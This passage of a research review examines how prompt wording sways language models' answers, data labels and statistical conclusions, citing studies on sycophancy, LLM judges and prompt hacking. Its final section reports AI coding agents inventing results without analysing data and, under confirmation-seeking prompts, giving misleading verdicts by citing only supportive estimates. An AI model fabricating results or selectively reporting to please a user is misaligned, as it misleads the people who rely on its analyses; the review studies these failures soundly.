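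Newer models resist "right?" more than older ones do. With the first wording, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often than with the neutral question, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Claude models ranged from 7 points more often (Claude 3 Haiku) to 39 points less often (Claude Sonnet 5.5). Five of the six model families went from agreeing more often than with the neutral question to agreeing less often, though not steadily. DeepSeek was the exception.

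The same models agree more often when the user states the preference plainly, so their resistance to "right?" doesn't necessarily mean they are becoming more independent of the user. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. The model GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often than its baseline under "right?" and 48 points more often under "I've settled on". Replacing "right?" with "correct?" produced much the same resistance, so the models seem to react more to the form of the request than to what the user wants. An analyst who tried "This is a climate project, right?" on a recent model and saw no inflation would have learned little about the effect of "We have already placed this project in the climate portfolio".

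Whether "right?" counts as raising or lowering agreement also depends on the neutral question. Parikh defines the effect as

effect of "right?" = share of "yes" with "right?" − share of "yes" with the neutral question

Adding "right?" to neutral questions lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of "yes" answers from 24% to 4% in the first wording and from 59% to 8% with "Should I go with Luna?" With both options named, the neutral rate was only 2%, so "right?" could hardly lower it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, "right?" raised the rate instead. In the first wording, the neutral rate was already 91%, which left little room for an increase, and "right?" added only 4 points. With both options named, the neutral rate was 56%, and "right?" added 29 points.

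More generally, when a change of wording raised a model's neutral figure by 10 points, its figure for "right?" rose by only about 6, so the measured effect fell by about 4. The panel therefore looks strongly resistant with "Should I go with Luna?", where 81 models agreed significantly less under "right?" and none agreed significantly more. With both options named, essentially the same models look almost evenly divided, as 14 agreed significantly less and 12 significantly more. A neutral baseline is still necessary to show that a prompt leads, but there can be several fair baselines, and the direction of the measured effect can depend on which one is used.

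Some of the apparent agreement was also a tendency to write "yes". Parikh repeated the first wording with the letters A and B standing for the two answers, and varied which letter meant which. The extra agreement that "right?" produced in Phi-4 fell from 24 points to 6. But of the 49 models that had clearly agreed less when the prompt included "right?", 48 still did when answering with letters.

### Stating a belief and asking for one side

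In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of stating a belief from the effect of telling the model how to respond to it. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to whether gravity makes objects fall, and ran each one ten times on six models. Every prompt began with a belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified." Half of the prompts then asked a yes/no question. The other half first told the model to focus either on reasons and evidence that supported the user's view or on those that challenged it.

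Their baseline is 0.5, and it takes a moment to see why. Suppose a model always says that gravity makes objects fall. A user who believes this asks for support, and the model's "yes" counts as obedient. The same user asks for a challenge, and the same "yes" counts as disobedient. The model scores 0.5 although the instruction had no effect on it. The prompts without an instruction work the same way, because half of them ask about the user's belief and half ask about its opposite. If the wording decides a share q of the answers and has no influence on the rest, the score is

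score = 0.5 + q/2

| Model | Answer followed the instruction | Answer matched the stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

By that formula, the instruction determined roughly two-thirds of Gemini's answers and a sixth of Claude's. The stated belief determined about 13% of Qwen's answers and a smaller share of the other models' answers.

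In the second column, Adas and colleagues count answers that were neither "yes" nor "no" in the total, which pulls the score of an uninfluenced model below 0.5. Gemini avoided a clear answer in 7.6% of the prompts without an instruction. Among its clear answers, 54% matched the user's belief, so it probably leans slightly toward agreement, even though its score is 0.50. The paper's discussion lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that a stated belief significantly affected, but the results table gives that effect a p-value of 0.21, which is not significant.

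A stated preference moved Parikh's models by 24 points, but a stated belief did little here, probably mainly because the topics differ. In Parikh's prompt, only the user's preference favours Luna over Willow, and the user is naming their own cat. Models already give firm answers about gravity and DNA, and apparently to several of the political questions too, so a stated opinion can't do much to an answer that starts at 99%.

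The instruction changed even those answers, with scores of 0.63 for the biology topic, 0.68 for physics and 0.75 for mathematics. The explanations show that this can happen without invented facts. The mathematics topic was whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and some models made the requested answer defensible by bringing in spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the angles don't add up to 180 degrees.

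A model should follow a request for one-sided evidence, because people should be able to hear the best case against their own view. But these prompts combine an instruction to focus on one side with a question about whether the claim is true. A careful person might list the one-sided evidence and still give a straight answer, while another might reasonably think the instruction covered the answer too. The obedience score can't separate cases where a model interpreted the instruction broadly from cases where the instruction overrode its judgement, so it overstates how often the second happens, to some unknown degree.

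The distinction matters less in a data pipeline, because whoever reads the column of labels takes each "yes" as a straight answer. The funder's prompt "List the evidence that this is a climate project, then choose A or B" is close to the support condition, so given these results, an analyst should worry about it more than any other version on the funder's list.

More reasoning did not help when Adas and colleagues ran Gemini, GPT-5 Nano and Claude at medium and high reasoning settings. The scores were nearly identical. They didn't compare reasoning with no reasoning, though, and some evidence suggests that reasoning can help there. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Ge and colleagues in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain-loss framing, where the same outcome is described as either lives saved or lives lost. The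 two findings are compatible because reasoning through a gain-loss problem can reveal that the two descriptions are equivalent, while reasoning through an instruction to argue one side only confirms that the user asked for it.

Extra information is a less reliable remedy for gain-loss framing. In the same paper, six models without reasoning could look up further facts before choosing. This narrowed the gap between the two framings in most models, but brought it within 10 points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and amount of information.

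### Why the directions disagree

FramingQA and Braun's study both used tasks from LegalBench, a legal benchmark, including one on whether evidence is hearsay, and both tested Llama 3.1 8B. So the age of the models or the difference between law and medicine can't alone explain why some results lean towards "yes" and others towards "no".

In Braun's hearsay results, the same change in wording shifted two models' answers in opposite directions. Of the 94 examples, 41 were hearsay. Switching from two named answers to a yes/no question cut the number that Llama 3.1 8B called hearsay from 48 to 28, but raised GPT-4o's number from 28 to 39. An analyst therefore can't correct a total by subtracting a single yes-bias that applies to all language models.

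Results agree more when researchers compare two opposite leading prompts than when they compare one leading prompt with a neutral question. All nine models in FramingQA were more accurate when the question named the right option than when it named a wrong one. All six models in Adas and colleagues' study followed the instruction to support or challenge more often than chance. Most of the contradictions arise where the result depends on a neutral version: "Cap" or "Uncapped" in Braun's case, and the three ways of asking about Luna in Parikh's. Researchers can predict the direction in which answers to opposite leading prompts will differ, but the direction of a shift from neutral depends on how the model happened to answer the neutral question.

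### Does rigid scoring exaggerate the effect?

A sceptic could attribute much of this to how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue this about prompt sensitivity in general. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded templates, and scored the results in two ways. For multiple choice, the traditional method checks which option has the highest next-word probability, without letting the model write an answer. In the second method, another model reads each written answer and judges whether it matches the correct one.

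The measured effect of wording depended heavily on the scoring method. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Rankings of the models also became much more stable. On a mathematics benchmark, where traditional scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording is an artifact of rigid matching.

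They are probably right about older benchmark results, but their human check still found some sensitivity to wording. People graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions and mixed for the other 27%. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a benchmark score. The templates were also neutral paraphrases, so stable scores across them are very little evidence of what happens when a prompt favours one answer.

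Using a model as the judge also moves the problem, since the judge has a prompt too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how much a judge's own verdicts depend on wording. They gave 25 judge models 880 items, with answers limited to a small fixed set such as "yes" and "no", so loose phrasing could not confuse the scoring. They also sent each judge exactly the same prompt twice, to find out how often it disagreed with itself for no reason at all, and then calculated

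cost of rewording = agreement across two identical prompts − agreement across two wordings

Rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on average when models judged whether statements were factually correct, and by 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same verdict on all 250 factual statements when the wording stayed the same, but changed its verdict on 11 of them when "factually correct" became "accurate" or the instruction was reworded in a similar way. Nobody independent checked that the paired instructions really ask for the same judgement, so some of those changes may be legitimate. In a smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that switching between two equivalent templates reversed a judge's majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

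On some tasks, though, ordinary variation in a prompt evidently does little harm. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 120 combinations of prompt, rating scale and model on each of two tasks, rating sentiment and toxicity. Agreement was 0.97 for sentiment and 0.96 for toxicity, where 1 is perfect. It may be this high because most of the texts are clearly positive, negative or toxic.

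Among the four studies of leading wording, the scoring objection hardly applies to Braun's, where 99.4% of the yes/no replies contained just "yes" or "no". Parikh classified replies with a simple rule based on the first word, and 88% of replies were a bare "yes" or "no". A person who read 150 of the longer ones, without knowing which prompt had produced them, could classify 145 and agreed with the rule on 143. The objection applies more to FramingQA. Kim and colleagues cut yes/no replies off after eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and required an exact match, so a reply that began with an explanation would lose the point. That could lower the scores in general, but it doesn't readily explain why they were so much higher when the question named the right option than when it named a wrong one.

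### What one-word answers leave out

Strict formats make answers easy to count, but they also merge answers that mean different things. Parikh's reader went through 47 longer replies that began with "no" and found that 24 were refusals or versions of "it depends". A newer model that appears to resist a leading question may therefore be declining to answer, for example when asked to choose a name for a stranger's cat. The funder's answer field would hide the same difference.

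Pipelines often ask for something other than a one-word answer, and researchers disagree about how this affects the results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews some studies in which forced choices make models' answers look more random and others in which removing the forced choice strengthens cultural effects. For simple questions, the most popular answers mostly stay the same. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name things such as a tree, and "oak" made up 94% of one-word answers and 95% of free replies. But how unusual each model's answers were, compared with other models', changed considerably between the formats (a correlation of 0.58), and the most popular painter changed from Picasso to Van Gogh.

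Software usually asks for a structured format such as JSON, which puts each answer in a named field. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) repeated the one-word test with replies in such formats and found that the answers became less varied. The test used open questions with many possible answers, so it doesn't show whether a JSON field makes a model more or less likely to follow a leading prompt.

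Adas and colleagues came closest to the funder's setup, since their prompts asked for a "yes" or "no" and a brief explanation, but their ten topics are very different from a batch of project descriptions. The size of a wording effect depends heavily on how many records are borderline, and experimenters choose their records. Parikh deliberately picked decisions that could go either way, which makes an effect easier to detect but its size a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere. The same phrase might flip a few hundred labels if 9,000 of the funder's 10,000 projects are clearly not about climate, but it could flip thousands if half of them mention flooding or energy.

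## Experiments that follow biased labels to statistical findings

A few hundred flipped labels matter only if they change the conclusions people draw from the data. Researchers can measure how often that happens by using records that people have already labelled. They run the same statistical test on the human labels and on the model's labels, then check whether the conclusions agree.

Baumann and colleagues, who defined LLM hacking, traced how biased labels affect statistical findings, using 21 datasets from published social science. The datasets covered 37 labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

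The team then needed hypotheses to test. They got 2,361 by splitting the datasets into pairs of groups and asking whether a label was more common in one group than in the other. For example, do Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones? For each hypothesis they fitted a logistic regression,

log odds of the label = α + βx

where x is 1 for texts in one group and 0 for texts in the other, so β measures the difference between the groups. The result is a significant difference in one direction, a significant difference in the other, or no significant difference. The human labels supply the reference conclusion. The model's labels can lead to a false positive (a difference that the human labels don't show), miss a difference that the human labels do show, or reverse it.

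### Picking a prompt at random and picking one on purpose

Baumann and colleagues report two measures. The first is the risk that an honest analyst using a reasonable configuration (a choice of model and prompt) reaches a wrong conclusion. The second is feasibility, the share of hypotheses for which at least one configuration gives the wrong conclusion that a dishonest analyst wants.

| Wrong conclusion | Risk with GPT-4o | Feasibility with all 18 models |
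|---|---|---|
| False positive | 26% | 94.4% |
| Real difference missed | 32% | 98.1% |
| Real difference reversed | 4% | 68.3% |

They combine the three risks into one figure by giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

risk = (false positives + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

For GPT-4o this is about 31%, and the other top models are close. The smallest models, with about one billion parameters, reach 50%. Random labels give 53%, so the smallest models' labels are barely more useful for testing hypotheses than random ones.

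The size of an effect was harder to get right than its direction. When GPT-4o's labels led to a correct significant result, the estimated effect was off by about 40% on average. High accuracy on individual labels didn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. Baumann and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses members of a category or wrongly includes others. In one task, some configurations scored 0.93 but gave wrong conclusions half the time.

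The team generated the hypotheses systematically, and about half compare texts that contain some keyword with texts that don't. A keyword can affect the labels directly. If a model is more likely to label a tweet a complaint when it mentions Trump, it will produce a false difference between tweets with and without the name, just as the word "flooding" did for the funder's coastal projects. Keyword comparisons may therefore produce more false positives than the comparisons researchers usually make, so we shouldn't infer that 31% of published findings based on model labels are wrong.

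Some of the errors are also near misses. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, the model's conclusion counts as wrong even though the two results are almost identical. False positives were most common, at close to 70%, when the human result was just short of significance. But wrong conclusions remained frequent far from the threshold, so near misses can't explain most of them.

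Treating human labels as truth probably has the opposite effect. To get reliable labels, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human coders disagreed. Those are likely to be the borderline texts, where prompt wording has the most influence, and a real pipeline has to label them too.

### How hard a dishonest analyst has to look

The 94.4% figure assumes the analyst can choose among all 18 models, including tiny ones that a careful reviewer would question. With only the seven best models, the analyst could get a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a real difference, and could make the real difference disappear in 68.1% of the others.

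These numbers also imply that a dishonest analyst would often need only a few attempts to get a false positive. Across the seven models, the average configuration gave one about 27% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of the 35 or more configurations (seven models with five or more prompts each) would almost always give a false positive. But for 30% of the hypotheses, no configuration did, so the errors must cluster in the other 70%. For those hypotheses, an average of about 39% of configurations gave a false positive (0.27 divided by 0.70).

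Baumann and colleagues conclude that a few paraphrases can make virtually anything look statistically significant. Their main feasibility figures are weaker evidence for the effect of wording than this suggests, because the analyst could also change the model. However, the prompts were not designed to be leading. Most of the 199 came from earlier studies or from guidelines for human coders, and the 72 paraphrases that the team added were meant to keep the meaning. An analyst who deliberately used leading wording, such as "at all", would presumably find it easier to get a significant result.

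### Why prompts seem not to matter on average

In the same study, Baumann and colleagues ran a regression to find out what predicts a wrong conclusion. Two features of the prompt, whether it contained worked examples and whether it was detailed or brief, together accounted for about 0.1% of the variance that the regression explained. This seems to contradict the finding that choosing among prompts and models can produce almost any result.

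Suppose the funder's analyst has five paraphrases of the climate question, and there is no real difference between coastal and inland projects. Under the five paraphrases, the coastal rate minus the inland rate is −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 percentage points. The average is zero, so a study of average effects would find that wording doesn't matter. But with 5,000 projects in each group, a 3-point gap in either direction is highly statistically significant. An honest analyst who picks one paraphrase at random therefore has a 40% chance of a false positive, while a dishonest one can get a false positive every time and choose which group comes out ahead.

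The regression couldn't have detected much of this. It used broad features of prompts, so if one paraphrase raised a difference in one dataset and lowered it in another, the two effects would cancel. It also controlled for labelling accuracy, which hides part of a prompt's effect, since a better prompt reduces errors partly by raising accuracy. The regression explained only 15% of the variation in wrong conclusions. Even the choice of model accounted for just 2.5% of that explained part, which would not justify using a one-billion-parameter model.

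An analyst can reasonably conclude that adding examples or detail to a prompt won't make a finding safe. The small percentage doesn't show that a particular wording is harmless.

### How this differs from p-hacking

P-hacking means adjusting the data or the analysis until a result becomes significant, for instance by measuring several outcomes and reporting only the significant one. Trying prompts until one produces the desired result is clearly similar. Kosch and Feger argue that the two differ because p-hackers misuse neutral tools, and others can expose the misuse by reproducing the analysis. Language models are already biased, so even an analyst who uses one correctly may get a biased result.

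Baumann and colleagues' risk figures support this. GPT-4o's false-positive risk was 26% even when nobody was trying to cheat. It would have been zero if GPT-4o's labels had matched the human labels, because the tests on the two sets of labels would have been identical.

Prompt hacking also happens earlier than p-hacking, because it changes the data rather than the analysis. The researcher can then run a single, ordinary test. A reviewer who downloads the labels and repeats that test will get the published result and may well be reassured.

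How easily a researcher can manipulate the labels is probably a bigger problem than the randomness of model output, which Kosch and Feger emphasize and which makes findings hard to reproduce. Baumann and colleagues set the temperature to zero and still got wrong conclusions. A researcher could also manipulate human coders, by recruiting selectively or slanting their instructions, but Baumann and colleagues think the expense and logistics make this impractical on a large scale. With a model, the researcher can rewrite the prompt in seconds, and each new version is in effect a new coder.

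In Baumann and colleagues' experiments, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from a model's labels ranged from as low as 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. Because the risk varies so much between tasks, Kosch and Feger's advice on using language models for most data analysis, "just don't do it", goes further than the evidence requires. But analysts can't tell how risky their own task is without checking some of the model's labels against human ones. They can't infer it from strong agreement among the human coders, because Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between that agreement and the risk.

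### When the total is wrong

Often the finding is a total rather than a comparison between groups, as it is for the funder. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three open models with seven billion parameters label tweets under four prompts. One prompt gave only the task, one added language about safety and avoiding harm, one described the model as a labelling function, and one allowed brief reasoning before the answer. The table shows each model's lowest and highest totals across the four prompts.

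| | Human labels | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets opposing abortion | 67.5% | 25–30% | 37–54% | 41–47% |
| Tweets containing hate speech | 43.0% | 37–47% | 65–75% | 68–71% |

No prompt came close to the true share of tweets opposing abortion. Changing the prompt moved Mistral's estimate by 17 points, which could easily alter a conclusion, but even its best prompt left an error nearly as large. Two models also greatly overestimated hate speech. An analyst who switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through a project could wrongly report a surge in hate speech.

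With the safety language in the prompt, all three models flagged slightly fewer tweets as hateful, though one might expect a reminder about harm to make them flag more. One therefore can't reliably predict from a prompt's slant whether it will raise or lower the total.

With the plain prompt, Zephyr's hate-speech total was exactly right, at 43.0%. It had found 68.4% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and the mistakes happened to cancel:

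0.684 × 0.43 + 0.239 × 0.57 = 43.0%

The cancellation depends on how common hate speech is. If the same error rates held for another collection in which 10% of tweets were hateful, Zephyr would label 28% as hateful. An analyst who checked the total on the first collection and then used the model to compare it with the second would badly understate the difference.

### How much does wording matter?

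The results of four studies of prompt design seem hard to reconcile, partly because researchers use "wording" to mean anything from a synonym to a complete set of definitions.

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) argue that wording barely matters. They turned three codebooks from experimental economics into prompts for two GPT 5.4 models and two Qwen 3.5 models. They then paraphrased the prompts by translating them into Turkish or German and back into English. This changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model when the prompts contained no worked examples. Giving the model an expert role made no significant difference when the prompt contained the full codebook.

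McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, found much less stability in six open models on four political-science tasks. They compared a standard prompt with one that began by calling the model an expert political scientist and one that encouraged step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over the models, each addition had an effect close to zero. But on one task, judging how near or distant speeches made climate change seem, the expert role cut Llama 3.1's F1 score from 0.57 to 0.23, while step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.64. On another task, step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek R1's score from 0.71 to 0.47.

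Çelebi and Penczynski suspect that results like these come from vague prompts or small models. That doesn't fit the Llama case very well, because the model has 70 billion parameters and the prompt used the same definitions and examples as the human coders. However, it was an older model, and McLaren and colleagues ran it in a compressed form. Some of the drop may also be noise, because the temperature was well above zero and only about 110 of the 1,037 sentences mentioned environmental impacts, which left few cases for the later steps.

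McLaren and colleagues rank prompt style as the decision with the least impact, and advise analysts to choose a model first. That advice is sensible for raising accuracy, since the models' average scores differed by more than 0.15. But the ranking has the same weakness as Baumann and colleagues' regression when used to judge how much damage a prompt can do. The 0.34 fall in the Llama case was larger than the spread between models.

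There is less dispute that the content of a prompt matters, although the benefit of adding content depends on the concept. When Çelebi and Penczynski replaced their full instructions with one-line category descriptions, GPT 5.4's accuracy at grading the level of strategic thinking in players' messages fell from 81% to 47%. Its accuracy at deciding whether a message contained a promise fell only from 74% to 73%. This is probably because "promise" is an everyday word, while the levels of strategic thinking are a technical scheme that a model has to learn from the prompt.

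A familiar word can also make a definition less effective. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine models label posts for toxicity, hate speech and similar categories, at first giving them only the category's name. They then added the dataset's definition, some examples or both, and also tried software that selects examples automatically. These additions corrected 34.8% of the models' original errors. Errors that a model had made with high confidence were especially likely to remain.

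Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how closely the explanation matched each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets). Models' ability to recall the texts themselves was not positively correlated with accuracy. Like "toxic", "climate project" is a familiar term, so the funder's analyst could write a careful definition and still get many labels based on the ordinary meaning.

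Casanova and colleagues (*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, 2026) deliberately gave models a definition from the wrong dataset. Narrower definitions produced fewer "toxic" labels and broader ones produced more. A definition can therefore change the number of "toxic" labels while leaving most of the original mistakes in place. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, so a pipeline that sends only low-confidence labels to a person would not catch a definition chosen to produce a particular count.

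Examples may work better than definitions for familiar concepts. In the promise task, adding 21 worked examples to the full instructions raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 14 points. But in McLaren and colleagues' tests, examples slightly lowered the average scores of the two models that had done best without them. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) likewise reports that adding relevant context does not steadily increase accuracy.

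Requests about the form of the answer can also shift labels. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 prompts that combined four choices: whether to include definitions, whether to ask for labels or numerical scores, whether to request an explanation, and whether to shorten the prompt. Running them on three models and four tasks produced 362,928 labels. ChatGPT's accuracy at identifying how news headlines framed gun violence varied by up to 14% between prompts.

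ChatGPT labelled 34% more content as neutral when the prompt asked for an explanation. This is more worrying for a data pipeline because the request appears to favour no answer, and an analyst might add it only to make the labels easier to check. The funder's original prompt did this when it asked for "a short reason". The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the effect may be out of date.

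A prompt can also determine which records get labeled. Adding definitions to the headline task reduced the usable share of Google PaLM 2's answers from 40% to less than 1%, largely because the model refused to answer. Atreja and colleagues followed standard practice and calculated accuracy only from usable answers. But a pipeline that drops the rest without reporting it could compute a total from a few unrepresentative records.

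### What accuracy can hide

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using accuracy as the outcome. Suppose a new wording finds 50 climate projects that the old one missed, but adds 50 false ones. Accuracy stays the same because the number of errors hasn't changed, yet the count of climate projects rises by 100. Çelebi and Penczynski's result of less than one point is therefore good evidence that paraphrasing a detailed codebook doesn't make a capable model much worse, but weaker evidence that the counts in each category stay the same.

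Çelebi and Penczynski also describe their material as a best case. Their players wrote short messages within the fixed rules of a game, and the codebooks defined the categories unusually well. Like Baumann and colleagues, they kept only messages on which the human coders agreed. The coders had disagreed quite often in the promise task, with an agreement score of 0.48 where 1 is perfect, so this filter probably removed many of the messages whose labels could have changed with the wording of the prompt.

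Çelebi and Penczynski's study still gives some reason to expect that the risk has fallen since Baumann and colleagues' experiment, which used models from 2024 and 2025. GPT 5.4 was less sensitive to presentation than the smaller models, and in the earlier experiment more capable models carried less risk. But GPT 5.4 disagreed with the human labels on 12–18% of messages even with full instructions and examples. Whether errors at that rate produce false findings depends on whether they are more common in one group than another, and Çelebi and Penczynski did not test hypotheses about groups.

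Researchers often don't publish the instructions they gave their human coders, which is an obstacle for newer replications. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) revisits published political-science studies, most of which did not publish their codebooks, so the replication team constructed one for each study. GPT-5.5 drafted the definitions from each article, and the team checked every part against the article. This is a reasonable way to recover a missing codebook, but the article also contains the original findings, so the definitions could be biased toward reproducing them, even if everyone involved was trying to be faithful to the source.

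## Experiments with AI agents that analyse data

In the experiments so far, the model only labelled records, and a person chose and ran the statistical test. An AI agent can do all of this. It is a language model connected to tools, so it can open files, write and run code, read the output and choose its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. The funder's analyst could give an agent the finished table and ask, "Are coastal projects more likely to be about climate?" The agent would make a series of choices that the analyst may never look at, then return code, charts and a written conclusion.

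| Choice | Two options that a statistician could defend |
|---|---|
| Exclusions | Keep projects with one-line descriptions, or drop them |
| Variables | Call a project coastal because of its office address, or because of where the work happens |
| Model | Compare the raw rates, or adjust for budget and year |
| Test | Treat every project as independent, or allow for organisations that run several |
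| Verdict | Say "yes" if the main comparison is significant, or if most comparisons point the same way |

With only two options each, the first four choices alone allow 16 different analyses. Statisticians call each combination of choices a specification. The number it produces is the estimate, and what the agent writes about its estimates is the verdict. A leading prompt can steer the estimate by changing which specification the agent runs or reports. It can also steer only the verdict, so the report's conclusion may be wrong even if every number in it is sound.

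### Instructions to find support

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three datasets, each with one hypothesis to test. The first was that soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, the second that AI help makes programmers slower, and the third that people who watch more TV news show a stronger link between their ideology and their policy positions. In an earlier study of the soccer data, 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Each agent received a definition of the quantity to estimate and chose nearly everything else.

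Four models from the Claude and Qwen families analysed data under five prompts. One was neutral, a sceptical one told the agent to suspect that the hypothesis was false, and a hopeful one told it to expect confirmation but still use sound methods. The other two were confirmation-seeking prompts, which instruct an agent to look for analyses that support a stated hypothesis. The stronger of these made finding support the overriding goal.

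In every dataset, agents called the hypothesis "supported" least often under the sceptical prompt and most often under the strongest confirmation-seeking one. The gap between these two prompts ranged from 34 percentage points for TV news to 66 for the programmers. Prompts that only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect, and their p-values looked much like those under the neutral prompt.

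This is fairly reassuring for an analyst who only mentions a hunch. The 66 points are also weak evidence of how accidental wording affects results, because nobody would write the confirmation-seeking prompts by mistake. Those prompts replaced the neutral prompt entirely and gave detailed advice on how to search.

In pilot runs, some agents invented results or recalled the published findings without analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit the full record of every run, including its code and intermediate output. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The table shows the share that failed.

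| Instruction | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Hopeful | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Confirmation-seeking | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | 57% | 48% | 84% |

Removing the failed runs narrowed the gap in verdicts but didn't close it. Auditing runs one at a time probably can't close it, because an agent can pass by making only defensible choices that all favour the hypothesis. Sonnet audited its own runs, so its low failure rate under the first three prompts could reflect lenient auditing as well as better work.

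The p-values give some idea of where the prompts had their effect. For the referees and the programmers, confirmation-seeking prompts produced lower p-values, so they affected the analysis itself. For TV news, the p-values barely differed between prompts but the verdicts still differed by 34 points, which suggests that agents described similar results more favourably.

Bertran and colleagues may have slightly exaggerated the drop in p-values. The confirmation-seeking prompts recommended one-sided tests, which halve the p-value of an effect in the predicted direction. The researchers assumed that agents had reported two-sided p-values, so they halved the p-value of every effect in that direction. If an agent had already reported a one-sided p-value for such an effect, it would have been halved twice.

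### Sound numbers under a misleading summary

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) measured the agents' estimates and verdicts separately. They asked Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, using international survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent did 20 runs with a neutral prompt and 20 with a confirmatory prompt, which told it to select results that fitted the hypothesis.

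| | Neutral prompt | Confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: estimates that significantly support the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs with the verdict "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates that significantly support the hypothesis | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs with the verdict "support" | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, but its verdict usually reversed. This is possible because a single run contains many estimates, about 53 on average with the neutral prompt. If a run has 50 estimates, and 26% of them significantly support the hypothesis, Claude Code can accurately cite 13 supporting results in its summary and leave out the other 37.

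A manager who reads only the summary can't notice this problem. Rerunning the code won't reveal it either because, as with prompt hacking, the numbers will be the same. Even a researcher testing the agent for bias would miss it if they compared only the agent's estimates under the two prompts.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies in advance what would count as support, such as "at least four of the six main estimates are negative and significant". Claude Code included one in 11 of 20 plans with the neutral prompt and 8 of 20 with the confirmatory prompt. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule ended in "support".

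Having three fewer rules can't fully explain 16 more verdicts of "support". Among the runs that had a rule, none of the 11 with the neutral prompt ended in "support", compared with at least 6 of the 8 with the confirmatory prompt. The number of conclusions quoting a rule from the plan also fell from 10 to 2, so with the confirmatory prompt Claude Code apparently often wrote a rule and then based its verdict on something else. Some of the remaining rules may also have been easier to satisfy, since the number of demanding rules, those based on counting significant estimates, fell from 6 to 2.

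Codex mostly did not follow the confirmatory prompt. The share of its estimates that pointed significantly against the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. This is the direction the prompt encouraged, although Alizadeh and colleagues read the fall as a sign that the prompt wasn't steering Codex's specifications. With 20 runs per prompt, the fall could easily be chance, and so could the rise in Claude Code's supporting estimates. The verdicts moved far more than the estimates, but the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on the estimates.

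As with the AI agents, the human teams' conclusions matched their numerical results only loosely, and the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded.

Another way to isolate the verdict is to fix the numbers in advance. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model finished summaries of statistical results and asked it to explain them. They used four sets of results: a real effect, an apparent effect that a check had ruled out, a well-supported finding of no effect, and a study too small to tell. They paired each set with each of four prompts and collected 30 responses per combination, 480 in all. A second model judged whether each response reached the correct conclusion.

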